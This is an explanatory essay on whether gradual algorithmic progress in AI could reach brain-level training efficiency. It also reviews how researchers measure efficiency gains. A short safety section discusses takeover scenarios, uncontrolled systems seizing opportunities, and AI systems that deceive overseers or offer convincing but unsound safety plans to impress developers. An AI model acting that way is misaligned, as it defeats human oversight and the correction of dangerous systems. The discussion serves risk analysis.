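# Can gradual algorithmic progress reach brain-level efficiency without a sudden jump?

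## The two routes to brain-level efficiency

An AI system would have brain-level efficiency if it reached human-level general ability using about as much computation, or about as much data, as a person uses in growing up. Today's largest AI models learn from far more text than any person encounters in a lifetime, and training them probably takes more computation than a brain performs before adulthood. Better algorithms could narrow this gap, and there are two main views of how. One is that the gap shrinks year by year as developers improve the models they already build. The other is that a single missing insight could close most of it at once, using chips already in data centres.

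### Training and FLOP

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers start with random numbers, give the model a passage, compare its prediction with what came next, and use an automatic procedure to adjust every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of words is the first and longest-established part of training. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a program can grade.

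A FLOP, the unit of computation used here, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second. Training a network takes far more compute than using it once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives an example from image recognition: one network needs about 10^10 FLOP (a 1 followed by ten zeros) to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI carried out mostly during 2022.

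### Energy, computation and data

People who call the brain efficient may mean any of three things.

Brain-level efficiency may refer to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or a little more than 5,000 kilowatt-hours over thirty years. But the electricity a training run uses depends on the chips as well as the algorithm, and a newer chip can reduce it with no change to the algorithm. Energy use is therefore a poor guide to how good a learning algorithm is, and the argument about the two routes is mostly about computation and data.

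Computational efficiency is about the number of operations a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. Data efficiency is about how much it has to see. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for seventy years would get through about 3 billion words, whereas companies train large models on trillions. (A child also learns from sight, sound and touch, so a comparison in words alone makes the human look somewhat more frugal than she is.)

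Developers can trade data efficiency against computational efficiency. A developer who is short of text can run the model over the same pages many times, which saves data but uses more computation. One with plenty of text can use more of it to save computation. So an algorithm might match a person on data while still needing a warehouse of chips, or match a person on computation while still needing more text than anyone could read.

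### A human upbringing in FLOP

For computation there is a standard back-of-the-envelope estimate. Take a brain to be worth 10^15 FLOP per second and let it run for 10^9 seconds, which is just under 32 years:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

A brain learns while it runs, so there is no separate training compute to add. Published estimates of the brain's compute span several orders of magnitude, and 10^15 FLOP per second is a working figure. Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts, finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10%.

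That uncertainty carries over to the total. Carlsmith's plausible range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for an upbringing, while *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives a narrower range of 10^23 to 10^25 for thirty years of life. By the working figure, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as a human upbringing. At the low end of Carlsmith's range it took two thousand times as much, and at the high end only a fifth. There is clearly a gap in data. There is probably also a gap in computation, but its size is uncertain by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

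Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be *enough* to do what the brain does, given the right software, which he stresses may be very hard to create. The most efficient method might look nothing like a brain and need less computing power. He also assumes that memory and data movement keep pace with the arithmetic, which they often don't on real machines.

The second is that 10^24 FLOP covers one lifetime and leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader asked why forecasters should anchor on a lifetime when evolution had access to so much more data. Another replied that both anchors deserve some weight, with less on evolution because it searches so inefficiently. Byrnes argues that whatever evolution found has to fit into a rather small genome, so the inherited part can't be a vast store of knowledge. It could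 still be a very good design, which AI researchers would have to find for themselves.

### Gains, overhangs and jumps

Researchers compare an old training method with a new one by measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's compute divided by the new one's. If the old method took 300 units to reach some test score and the new one takes 100, the gain is 3. Independent gains multiply, so a later improvement with a gain of 2 would bring the total to 6, and reaching the same score would take 50 units.

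A gain of 3 also lets a developer with an unchanged budget train a model as good as the old method would have produced with three times the compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes this as a rise in "effective compute", the actual compute multiplied by the gain. It estimates recent algorithmic progress at several-fold a year, with very wide uncertainty. A single number for the gain is a simplification, since a method may help large training runs more than small ones.

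Efficiency gains apply to machines that people have already bought. A compute overhang is installed computing power that a better algorithm could immediately put to far greater use. Suppose a data centre can run a thousand copies of some system. If a new algorithm does the same work with a thousandth of the computation, the data centre can run a million copies the next day, as long as memory allows. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with the case where the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful systems remain few for a while.

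Writers use the term "compute overhang" loosely. *Taboo "compute overhang"* proposes separating an overhang that exists before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with human-level general ability) from one that matters afterwards. In the first case, someone finds the decisive algorithm before developers have scaled training up to the largest size they could manage. In the second, a working system already exists, and what matters is how much spare hardware it can spread onto. To show how much better algorithms can get out of a given machine, the wiki entry *Computing overhang* cites a production-planning benchmark that ran 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Spread evenly over fifteen years, the algorithmic gain would be roughly a doubling every year, so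 a gain this large need not involve a sudden jump.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it arrives. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts counts ten years or more as a moderate discontinuity and a hundred or more as a large one. Here, a sudden jump, or discontinuity, means a single step equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

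Algorithmic efficiency grows by multiplication, so people who disagree about the background rate of progress can also disagree about whether the same breakthrough was a discontinuity. If efficiency tripled every year, ten years of progress would be a factor of about 59,000. An insight that improved efficiency a thousandfold would then equal a little over six years of progress, which is below the ten-year threshold. If efficiency grew by only 30% a year, ten years of progress would be a factor of 14, and the same insight would equal 26 years, well above the threshold.

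### The two positions

Byrnes, who works on the safety of what he calls brain-like AGI, thinks one decisive insight is still missing. He expects a future AI to use learning algorithms similar to the brain's instead of those behind LLMs, and to need about a thousandth of the training compute that LLM developers were using in 2022, something like one gaming graphics card. He thinks this because the human cortex seems to run a fairly simple general-purpose learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet. Once researchers get that algorithm to do anything impressive, he expects them to reach superintelligence within two years at most, meaning an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He presents this as his belief and concedes that most of his colleagues in AI safety find the scenario far-fetched.

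Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, argued for the gradual route in a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects someone to have a weaker version of a more powerful method before anyone has the complete one. Developers would combine the weaker version with LLMs and run it on enormous clusters, because it would first become useful at that scale. Moving from systems a thousand times less compute-efficient than the brain to systems that match it would then take a good deal of ordinary research. He therefore expects developers with a much larger cluster to have built a system that can automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He thinks a sudden jump is possible but unlikely.

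The gradual view allows for important new ideas, even a new paradigm that changes the trend. The disagreement is over how much work remains once the idea exists. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, traces it to an older argument about machine learning. One school holds that people trying to do a particular thing soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware permit. The other expects a very large number of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first view, which fits his conclusion because the world would see little of a new paradigm's inefficient early stage if it matured quickly.

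Gradual progress can also be fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose writing shaped much of this debate, expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes him describing the first as enough for economic growth of perhaps 50% and the second as enough for 100%, and guessing that years separate them. But the gap could be much shorter and progress still continuous. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a 2023 talk, Davidson suggested that AI able to do all AI research might speed up software progress by, for example, a factor of ten, though bottlenecks might prevent it. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the old rate into one year without any single step large enough to count as a discontinuity.

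### Why gradual arrival seems safer

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that how much effort should go into preparing for a sudden arrival depends on how likely it is. It also depends on how much worse a sudden arrival would be than a gradual one, which people disagree about less than one might expect. A sudden arrival would be worse partly because there would be little warning. If Greenblatt is right, governments and the public will watch AI take over large parts of research and business before anything stronger appears, whereas if Byrnes is right, the dangerous method will look like an obscure academic specialty until almost the end.

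A gradual approach also lets developers test their safeguards on weaker systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If a safeguard fails during these tests, the result is more likely to be an accident than a permanent loss of control. Byrnes expects very little such testing on his route, because no sufficiently similar systems will exist beforehand.

If several companies or countries have systems at a similar level, the balance of power also means that no one system can easily overpower the rest. Christiano adds that well-behaved AI systems could use up "free energy", his term for opportunities an uncontrolled system might otherwise seize, such as profitable trades no one has made or chips no one has secured. A large compute overhang makes this harder because it leaves a lot of unexploited opportunity for whoever first has the better algorithm.

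None of this makes the final systems safe. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that even if mediocre AGIs arrived first and spent five years spreading across the world's chips, a later superintelligence could still outbid or crush them all. Byrnes thinks two or three more stages wouldn't help, because at least one would bring enough of an advantage to overwhelm everything before it. He accepts that small enough steps would change his conclusion, but doubts they will be that small. His argument is therefore weakest against people who expect very smooth progress, since they expect each new system to face rivals only slightly behind it.

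Even if the steps are tiny, overseers can't use a system too weak to deceive them to learn whether their safeguards would hold against one that could. Relying on the weaker systems for help is also risky. Byrnes points out that people are often impressed by wrong ideas about how to make AI safe, so an AI that aims only to impress its developers could give them a convincing plan that doesn't work.

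## How gains in algorithmic efficiency are measured

If algorithmic efficiency improves by 3× a year, the training compute needed for a given capability halves about every seven and a half months. Researchers have to infer the actual rate from models that different companies built in different years, and the companies often don't say how they built them.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate using image recognition. They retrained popular designs that came after AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, and measured how little compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Over seven or eight years, that is a gain of about 1.6× or 1.7× a year, faster than hardware improved under Moore's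 law. Hernandez and Brown also suggested that a slowdown would look like efficiency doubling only once every five years.

Researchers can afford to retrain old image classifiers but not the largest language models, whose developers also keep the recipes secret. Most later estimates therefore rely on records of when existing models came out, how much compute their training probably took, and how well they do on tests.

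### Fixing a level of capability

The more direct method starts from a level of capability, such as a score of 40 on an index of test results. The researcher lists the models that reach it, with their release dates and estimated training compute, and keeps only those that took less compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots the remaining models by release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line through them. The slope of this line gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that level falls.

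A variant of this method is to compare the scores of models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of some 16,000 questions across many subjects. To convert this improvement into a gain in compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with training compute among OpenAI's earlier GPT models, and calculated how much compute it would have taken to reach gpt-oss-20b's score on the same trend. The result corresponds to efficiency gains of 2× to 5× a year, or very roughly 30× to 3,000× over the five years.

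The earlier GPT models also got better software as they grew, so the curve through them overstates the effect of compute and understates the software gain. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, one that writes out long working before it answers, and the models on the curve are not. Some of its extra marks therefore come from computation during the test, which training compute doesn't include, and this makes the software gain look larger.

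Aaron Scher applied the fixed-level method to many models at once in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. For models from March 2023 to September 2025, he took compute estimates mostly from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line at every fifth point of the index. The median slope was 16× a year. A weighted average on a logarithmic scale, with weights he chose by judgement, was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

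The separate slopes range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The lowest is based on only two models, released five weeks apart. The highest is for an index score of 45, where the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. As Scher points out, nobody had discovered algorithms that were an order of magnitude better in that week.

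Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model largely determined the results. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still considered the method unreliable because its results vary so widely with choices that shouldn't matter, but he agreed that 3× a year is too low for this kind of progress. Scher adjusts his headline figure for other evidence and expects about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

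As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth as much training compute and did better on tests. That is an efficiency gain of roughly 40× a year, though a single pair from one company can't establish a trend.

The choice of accuracy level can affect the measured rate of progress even when the data are good. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried several levels on ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. At 60% accuracy, the compute requirement halved every 7.7 months, an efficiency gain of about 3× a year. At 88%, close to the best score at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, a gain of more than 200,000× a year. The second figure is hard to take literally because few models have reached a new level, and the first to reach it may have used far more compute than necessary.

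### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses all the models together. It starts from a formula for how performance depends on resources, adds a term for the date, and finds the values that fit the data best. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

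L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the amount of text it trains on. E is the error that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let both N and D count for more as the years pass. In place of N they put

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a starting year and α′ is the rate of progress. They did the same for D with a rate β′. A model from a later year then behaves in the equation as if it were larger, and had read more, than it really was. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the rate at which effective compute grows.

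They fitted the equation to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using scores on three standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval from 1.8× to a little over 6×. To check how much this depends on the exact equation, the researchers tried about ninety versions and tested each on models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gives nearly the same central estimate but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a gain of 256× a year.

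The term for the date creates a more serious problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that if software quality depends only on the year, every laboratory must have equally good software at any given time. That can't be right, and the resulting error doesn't average out. If the laboratories with the best software also gather the most data, the fit attributes to data some improvements that came from software, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If a laboratory with excellent software is already ahead and sees no need to gather more data, data looks less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation between software quality and data.

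Whitfill has one piece of evidence that the estimate may be too high. The exponent on data, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The yearly growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, so it may be about nine times too high. Because growth compounds, applying this correction to the whole estimate would reduce it from 2.7× a year to about 12% a year. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, has since conceded in his essay for Epoch AI that the objection might be devastating.

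However, a rate as low as 12% is hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons. Comparing the two Qwen models doesn't require a fitted exponent, and Scher found them close in ability even before the later stages of their training. Still, the objection makes the 2024 interval much less reliable than it seems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around a different problem. Language models often go from failing a benchmark to nearly perfect scores within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. The researchers combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability, in much the way that examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

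capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a recipe and differ in size. The average was 0.168, so that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models from 2023 onwards, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, or about 6×.

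Since k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 models alone imply 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20×, and the intervals for the three generations together range from 1× to 50×. These values of k come from only twelve models. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave 2.7× a year, but this is probably too low because, as in the GPT-3 example, newer models tend to have both more compute and better software. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20×, with a 95% interval from 7× to 40×, but it also does not separate the effects of compute and software well. The paper also includes a fixed-level estimate, with a median of 10× and individual results from 2× to 400×.

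Another estimate uses the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families to estimate that doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37% when the algorithm stays the same. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3× a year. Compute would have had to grow nearly 14-fold a year to produce that growth alone. It actually grew about fourfold, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for better software, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

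| Source | Models | Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 231 language models, 2012–2023 | statistical model | 3× | 1.8× to 6× (95%); Epoch AI later gave 1.5× to 64× with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | models from 2023–2025 | statistical model, using Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | the same collection | regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
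| Ho and colleagues (2025) | the same collection | fixed level | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× (range of results) |
| Scher | models from 2023–2025 | fixed level | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%), around his overall guess of 20× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | models in METR's tests, 2019–2025 | statistical model of time horizons | 3.5× (3× in Epoch AI's list) | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Epoch AI (2026) | published estimates | judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

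Epoch AI's 10× is Ho's best guess as of February 2026 and is meant to cover all stages of training. He adds that he might give a different number on another morning. He argues that the rate is several-fold a year because quite different approaches all give estimates in that range. But these approaches are less independent than they seem, because several use Epoch AI's own compute estimates, and both the *Rosetta Stone* paper and Whitfill and colleagues rely on the Llama 3.1 models. The evidence that compute requirements fall quickly is good, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the rate is 3× or 20× a year. The rate affects what should count as a sudden jump. At 10× a year, the ten-year threshold would be a factor of ten billion, instead of 59,000 at 3×.

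### Missing and doubtful data

Companies often don't disclose how much compute a model took, and outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200× a year because of a couple of mistaken entries in the database. The fixed-level method is especially vulnerable to such errors because it keeps only the model that used the least compute at each level. A large underestimate therefore sets a record and changes the slope, while a large overestimate usually drops out. Missing models also distort the result. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but Scher couldn't include it without a reliable figure, so the line is probably too steep.

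Most of the compute estimates also cover only pre-training, the stage of learning to predict text, and leave out the later stages, known as post-training. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the great majority of his models, though Grok 4 is an exception. When post-training grows and isn't counted, models look more efficient than they are. There isn't enough public information to work out a yearly rate for post-training alone. Epoch AI lists an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, which gives no reasoning for it, and a gain of about 10× from early reasoning models on some benchmarks. The 10× gain is for one innovation, so it can't go into the table as a yearly rate.

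Developers may also tune their models to the tests. If newer models are tuned more, their scores rise faster than their usefulness, and the measured efficiency gain is too large. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks in the *Rosetta Stone* paper on which a major laboratory had published at least one score with those on which none had. Models came out only 0.12 points higher on the published ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is mildly reassuring, but a company can tune a model to a test without publishing the score, and a model can improve on tests in general without improving as much at real work. Ho thinks such tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates.

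### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Scher's estimate of 16× to 60× is for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better algorithms. Measuring it would require knowing what the old algorithms could have done with far more compute than anyone gave them. Researchers can't observe that, so they train or find models of several sizes that were trained with the same recipe and extrapolate from them, as Ho and colleagues did with the Llama families.

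There are good reasons for catch-up to be faster. The first model to reach a level shows that it is possible, and sometimes how. Developers can also use that model to generate training material for smaller models, which is called distillation when the small model learns to imitate the large one's outputs. Distillation lets a developer reach an existing level with less compute, but it doesn't let them go beyond that level with the original amount. The compute count also normally covers only the small model, not the large one it learned from. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded known distilled models from their main 2025 estimate, although including them changed it only from 6× to 5×. Scher thinks they belong in a measure of catch-up, because future developers will have earlier models to learn from too.

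Shah expects catching up with Grok or Llama, which he thinks made up for weak algorithms with a great deal of compute, to look much faster than catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. A single average describes neither case well. If a method helps large training runs more than small ones, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports, the measured rate also depends on the size of the run.

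On a gradual route to brain-level efficiency, the frontier rate is the relevant one until some system has human-level general ability, because catch-up progress has to start from a model that already has the capability. After that, the catch-up rate determines how quickly the compute needed to train such a system falls towards the compute of a human upbringing.

### The cost of training and the cost of running

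A model can also become cheaper to use without becoming cheaper to train. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected past and current prices for running benchmarks. The price of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware, and some from competition, which can lower prices with no change in the software. To control for competition, they looked only at open models, which any company can download and host. They then divided out the improvement in hardware and attributed the remaining fall, about 3× a year, to better algorithms.

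In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares this figure with the 2024 estimate for training and a guess of about 4× a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes that the three agree closely. But training and running costs can move in opposite directions. In the Qwen pair, the newer model took a tenth of the training compute but costs more to run, because its price per token (a word or piece of a word) is similar and it writes many more tokens before it answers.

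For the same reason, prices per token make progress look faster than it is. Scher found that the price per token at a given capability had fallen by a median of 37× a year, several times faster than the price of completing a benchmark. People who want the best model available don't see their costs fall. The price of running frontier models on benchmarks rises by 3× to 18× a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models are larger and reason at greater length.

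*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pooled four existing estimates of efficiency progress and gave half the weight to running costs. For open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it uses an efficiency gain of 3.22× a year after adjusting for hardware (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×). That rate affects how many copies of a finished system the world's chips could run. The comparison with the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing depends on training compute, for which published estimates vary much more.

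## What the measured gains consist of

GPT-2 came out in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Both are Transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current LLMs. Anson Ho's best guess, in an essay for Epoch AI, is that algorithmic efficiency improves by 10× a year. At that rate, training would have become about a million times more efficient between the two models. Ho finds a gain of that size hard to explain from the designs alone, because the models don't look very different. Many small inventions might add up to it, or most of it might come from one or two large inventions or from better training data.

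Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and others at MIT FutureTech, a laboratory that studies trends in computing, tried to account for the gains one by one in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

### Small changes to the Transformer

Gundlach's team began with an ablation study, which measures how much worse a system gets when one part is replaced with an older version. They swapped the components of a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers one at a time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

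| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | transforms the signal inside each layer of the network | 1.17× |
| Rotary position encoding | keeps track of word order | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each step instead of after it | keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm | does the same rescaling more simply | 1.09× |
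| Cosine learning-rate schedule | sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training | less than 1.05× |
| AdamW optimiser | works out the adjustments themselves | 1.87×, later revised to 1.67× |

The papers that introduce such components usually report larger gains than later comparisons find, and Gundlach's measurements were also lower than the original claims.

The components' gains also overlap. Gundlach's team built a "retro" Transformer that undid the changes to activation, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, this version would need about 3.5 times as much compute. It needed only 1.33 times as much according to curves fitted through many training runs, or 2.7 times according to a comparison of individual runs. The team compares this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than a Model T did because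 the old engine suited the rest of the old car. Ablating one component therefore makes it look more important than it was. Adding up gains from separate papers would exaggerate progress for the same reason.

### The switch from LSTMs

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. A Transformer can look back directly at any earlier word in its input, and it processes many words at once during training.

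When Gundlach's team trained both kinds of network on the same web text, the Transformer was about 6 times more efficient at around 10^15 FLOP (7.9 times in a later revision of the paper) and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the compute that the first Transformers used in 2017 gives about 91 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 7.2 times from published models, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They concluded that the Transformer accounted for only about a fifth of the gains on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. But they used a single number for the Transformer's gain, and the experiments suggest that the gain grows with compute.

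The reason is in the fitted curves. For each kind of network, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fits

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where C is the training compute, 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and A and α are constants. The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio between the two grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The retro Transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close enough to the modern one that the gap between them hardly changes with scale.

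On a log-log graph of the avoidable part of the loss against compute, each kind of network appears as a straight line sloping down. The horizontal distance between two lines is the compute-equivalent gain. A small improvement such as SwiGLU shifts the line to the left without changing its slope, so the gain is the same for small and large training runs. The Transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's, so its gain over the LSTM grows with compute.

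This can make an old invention look like a series of new ones. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that everyone switches to Transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing for seven years except the size of the training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times larger with 2025's compute than with 2018's, someone who compares each year's models with LSTMs will find another tenfold gain, or nearly 40% a year, even though nobody improved the algorithm. Gundlach's team did a similar calculation for identical Transformers trained with growing amounts of compute. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

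It is less clear how much this affected the 2024 estimate. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that Ho and colleagues had data on many models from after 2018, at different dates and sizes. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a good statistical fit should show no progress. But later models nearly always used more compute, so it is hard to separate progress over time from the effect of more compute in these data. Ho now accepts that scaling up a few old inventions could explain much of what he measured.

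### The Chinchilla correction

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute to enlarge the model. By their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go to a little over threefold growth in each. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after their model. Later researchers traced the Kaplan team's mistake partly to small test models and to parameters the team had left out of its count.

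The mistake also mattered more at larger scales. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gain from correcting it is only about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.4× at 10^22 and more than 9× at 2 × 10^23. Byrnes thinks this is probably why the correction took so long, since the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

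### The total, and the period it covers

The first version of the paper estimates the combined gain over an LSTM at 21,400× for a training run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed 846× and the Chinchilla correction nearly 10×, which leaves about 2.5× for everything else. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 91% of the total.

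The same inventions produce much smaller gains at a smaller scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, gives the paper's figure for a fixed 10^18 FLOP as 155×. Almost all of that gain again comes from the Transformer, because the Chinchilla correction makes little difference at this scale.

The yearly rate depends on the starting year. Forethought counts from 2017, when the Transformer appeared, to 2025. Over that period, a gain of 21,400× means that the compute requirement halved about every 7 months, and 155× means about every 13 months. But Gundlach's LSTM is a generic design that was available in 2012. To compare their results with the 2024 estimate, Gundlach's team counted from 2012 to 2023 and used the lower compute of 2023, which gave a gain of 6,930×, or 2.23× a year. Counting the full 21,400× from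 2012 to 2025 gives nearly the same rate, about 2.15× a year, which is a halving every 11 months rather than every 7.

All these totals come from the first version of the paper. The revised version lowers the gain for 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The 22,000× gain that Gundlach's team set out to explain is about 6.5 times what they can account for. The difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, inventions nobody tested, or errors in either number.

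### Extrapolating from small experiments

The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The largest Transformer had no more than 29 million parameters, and no training run exceeded about 10^18 FLOP. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. To estimate the gain at 10^23 FLOP, Gundlach's team extended the fitted lines by at least five orders of magnitude, and over that distance a small error in a slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. In the revised paper, the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the curves fixed to the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP. The total for 2023 then ranges from 485× to 35,860×.

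Ho adds in his Epoch AI essay that the difference in slope might change with scale. A straight line fitted to small models may not fit large ones, and few people have trained LSTMs large enough to check.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. When they dropped one standard part of the older LSTM setup, the best loss for a small LSTM improved from 6.5 to 5.9. Other changes might help as much and make the LSTM's line steeper. Earlier research on scaling is mixed. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, but Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between pure Transformers and Transformer–LSTM hybrids.

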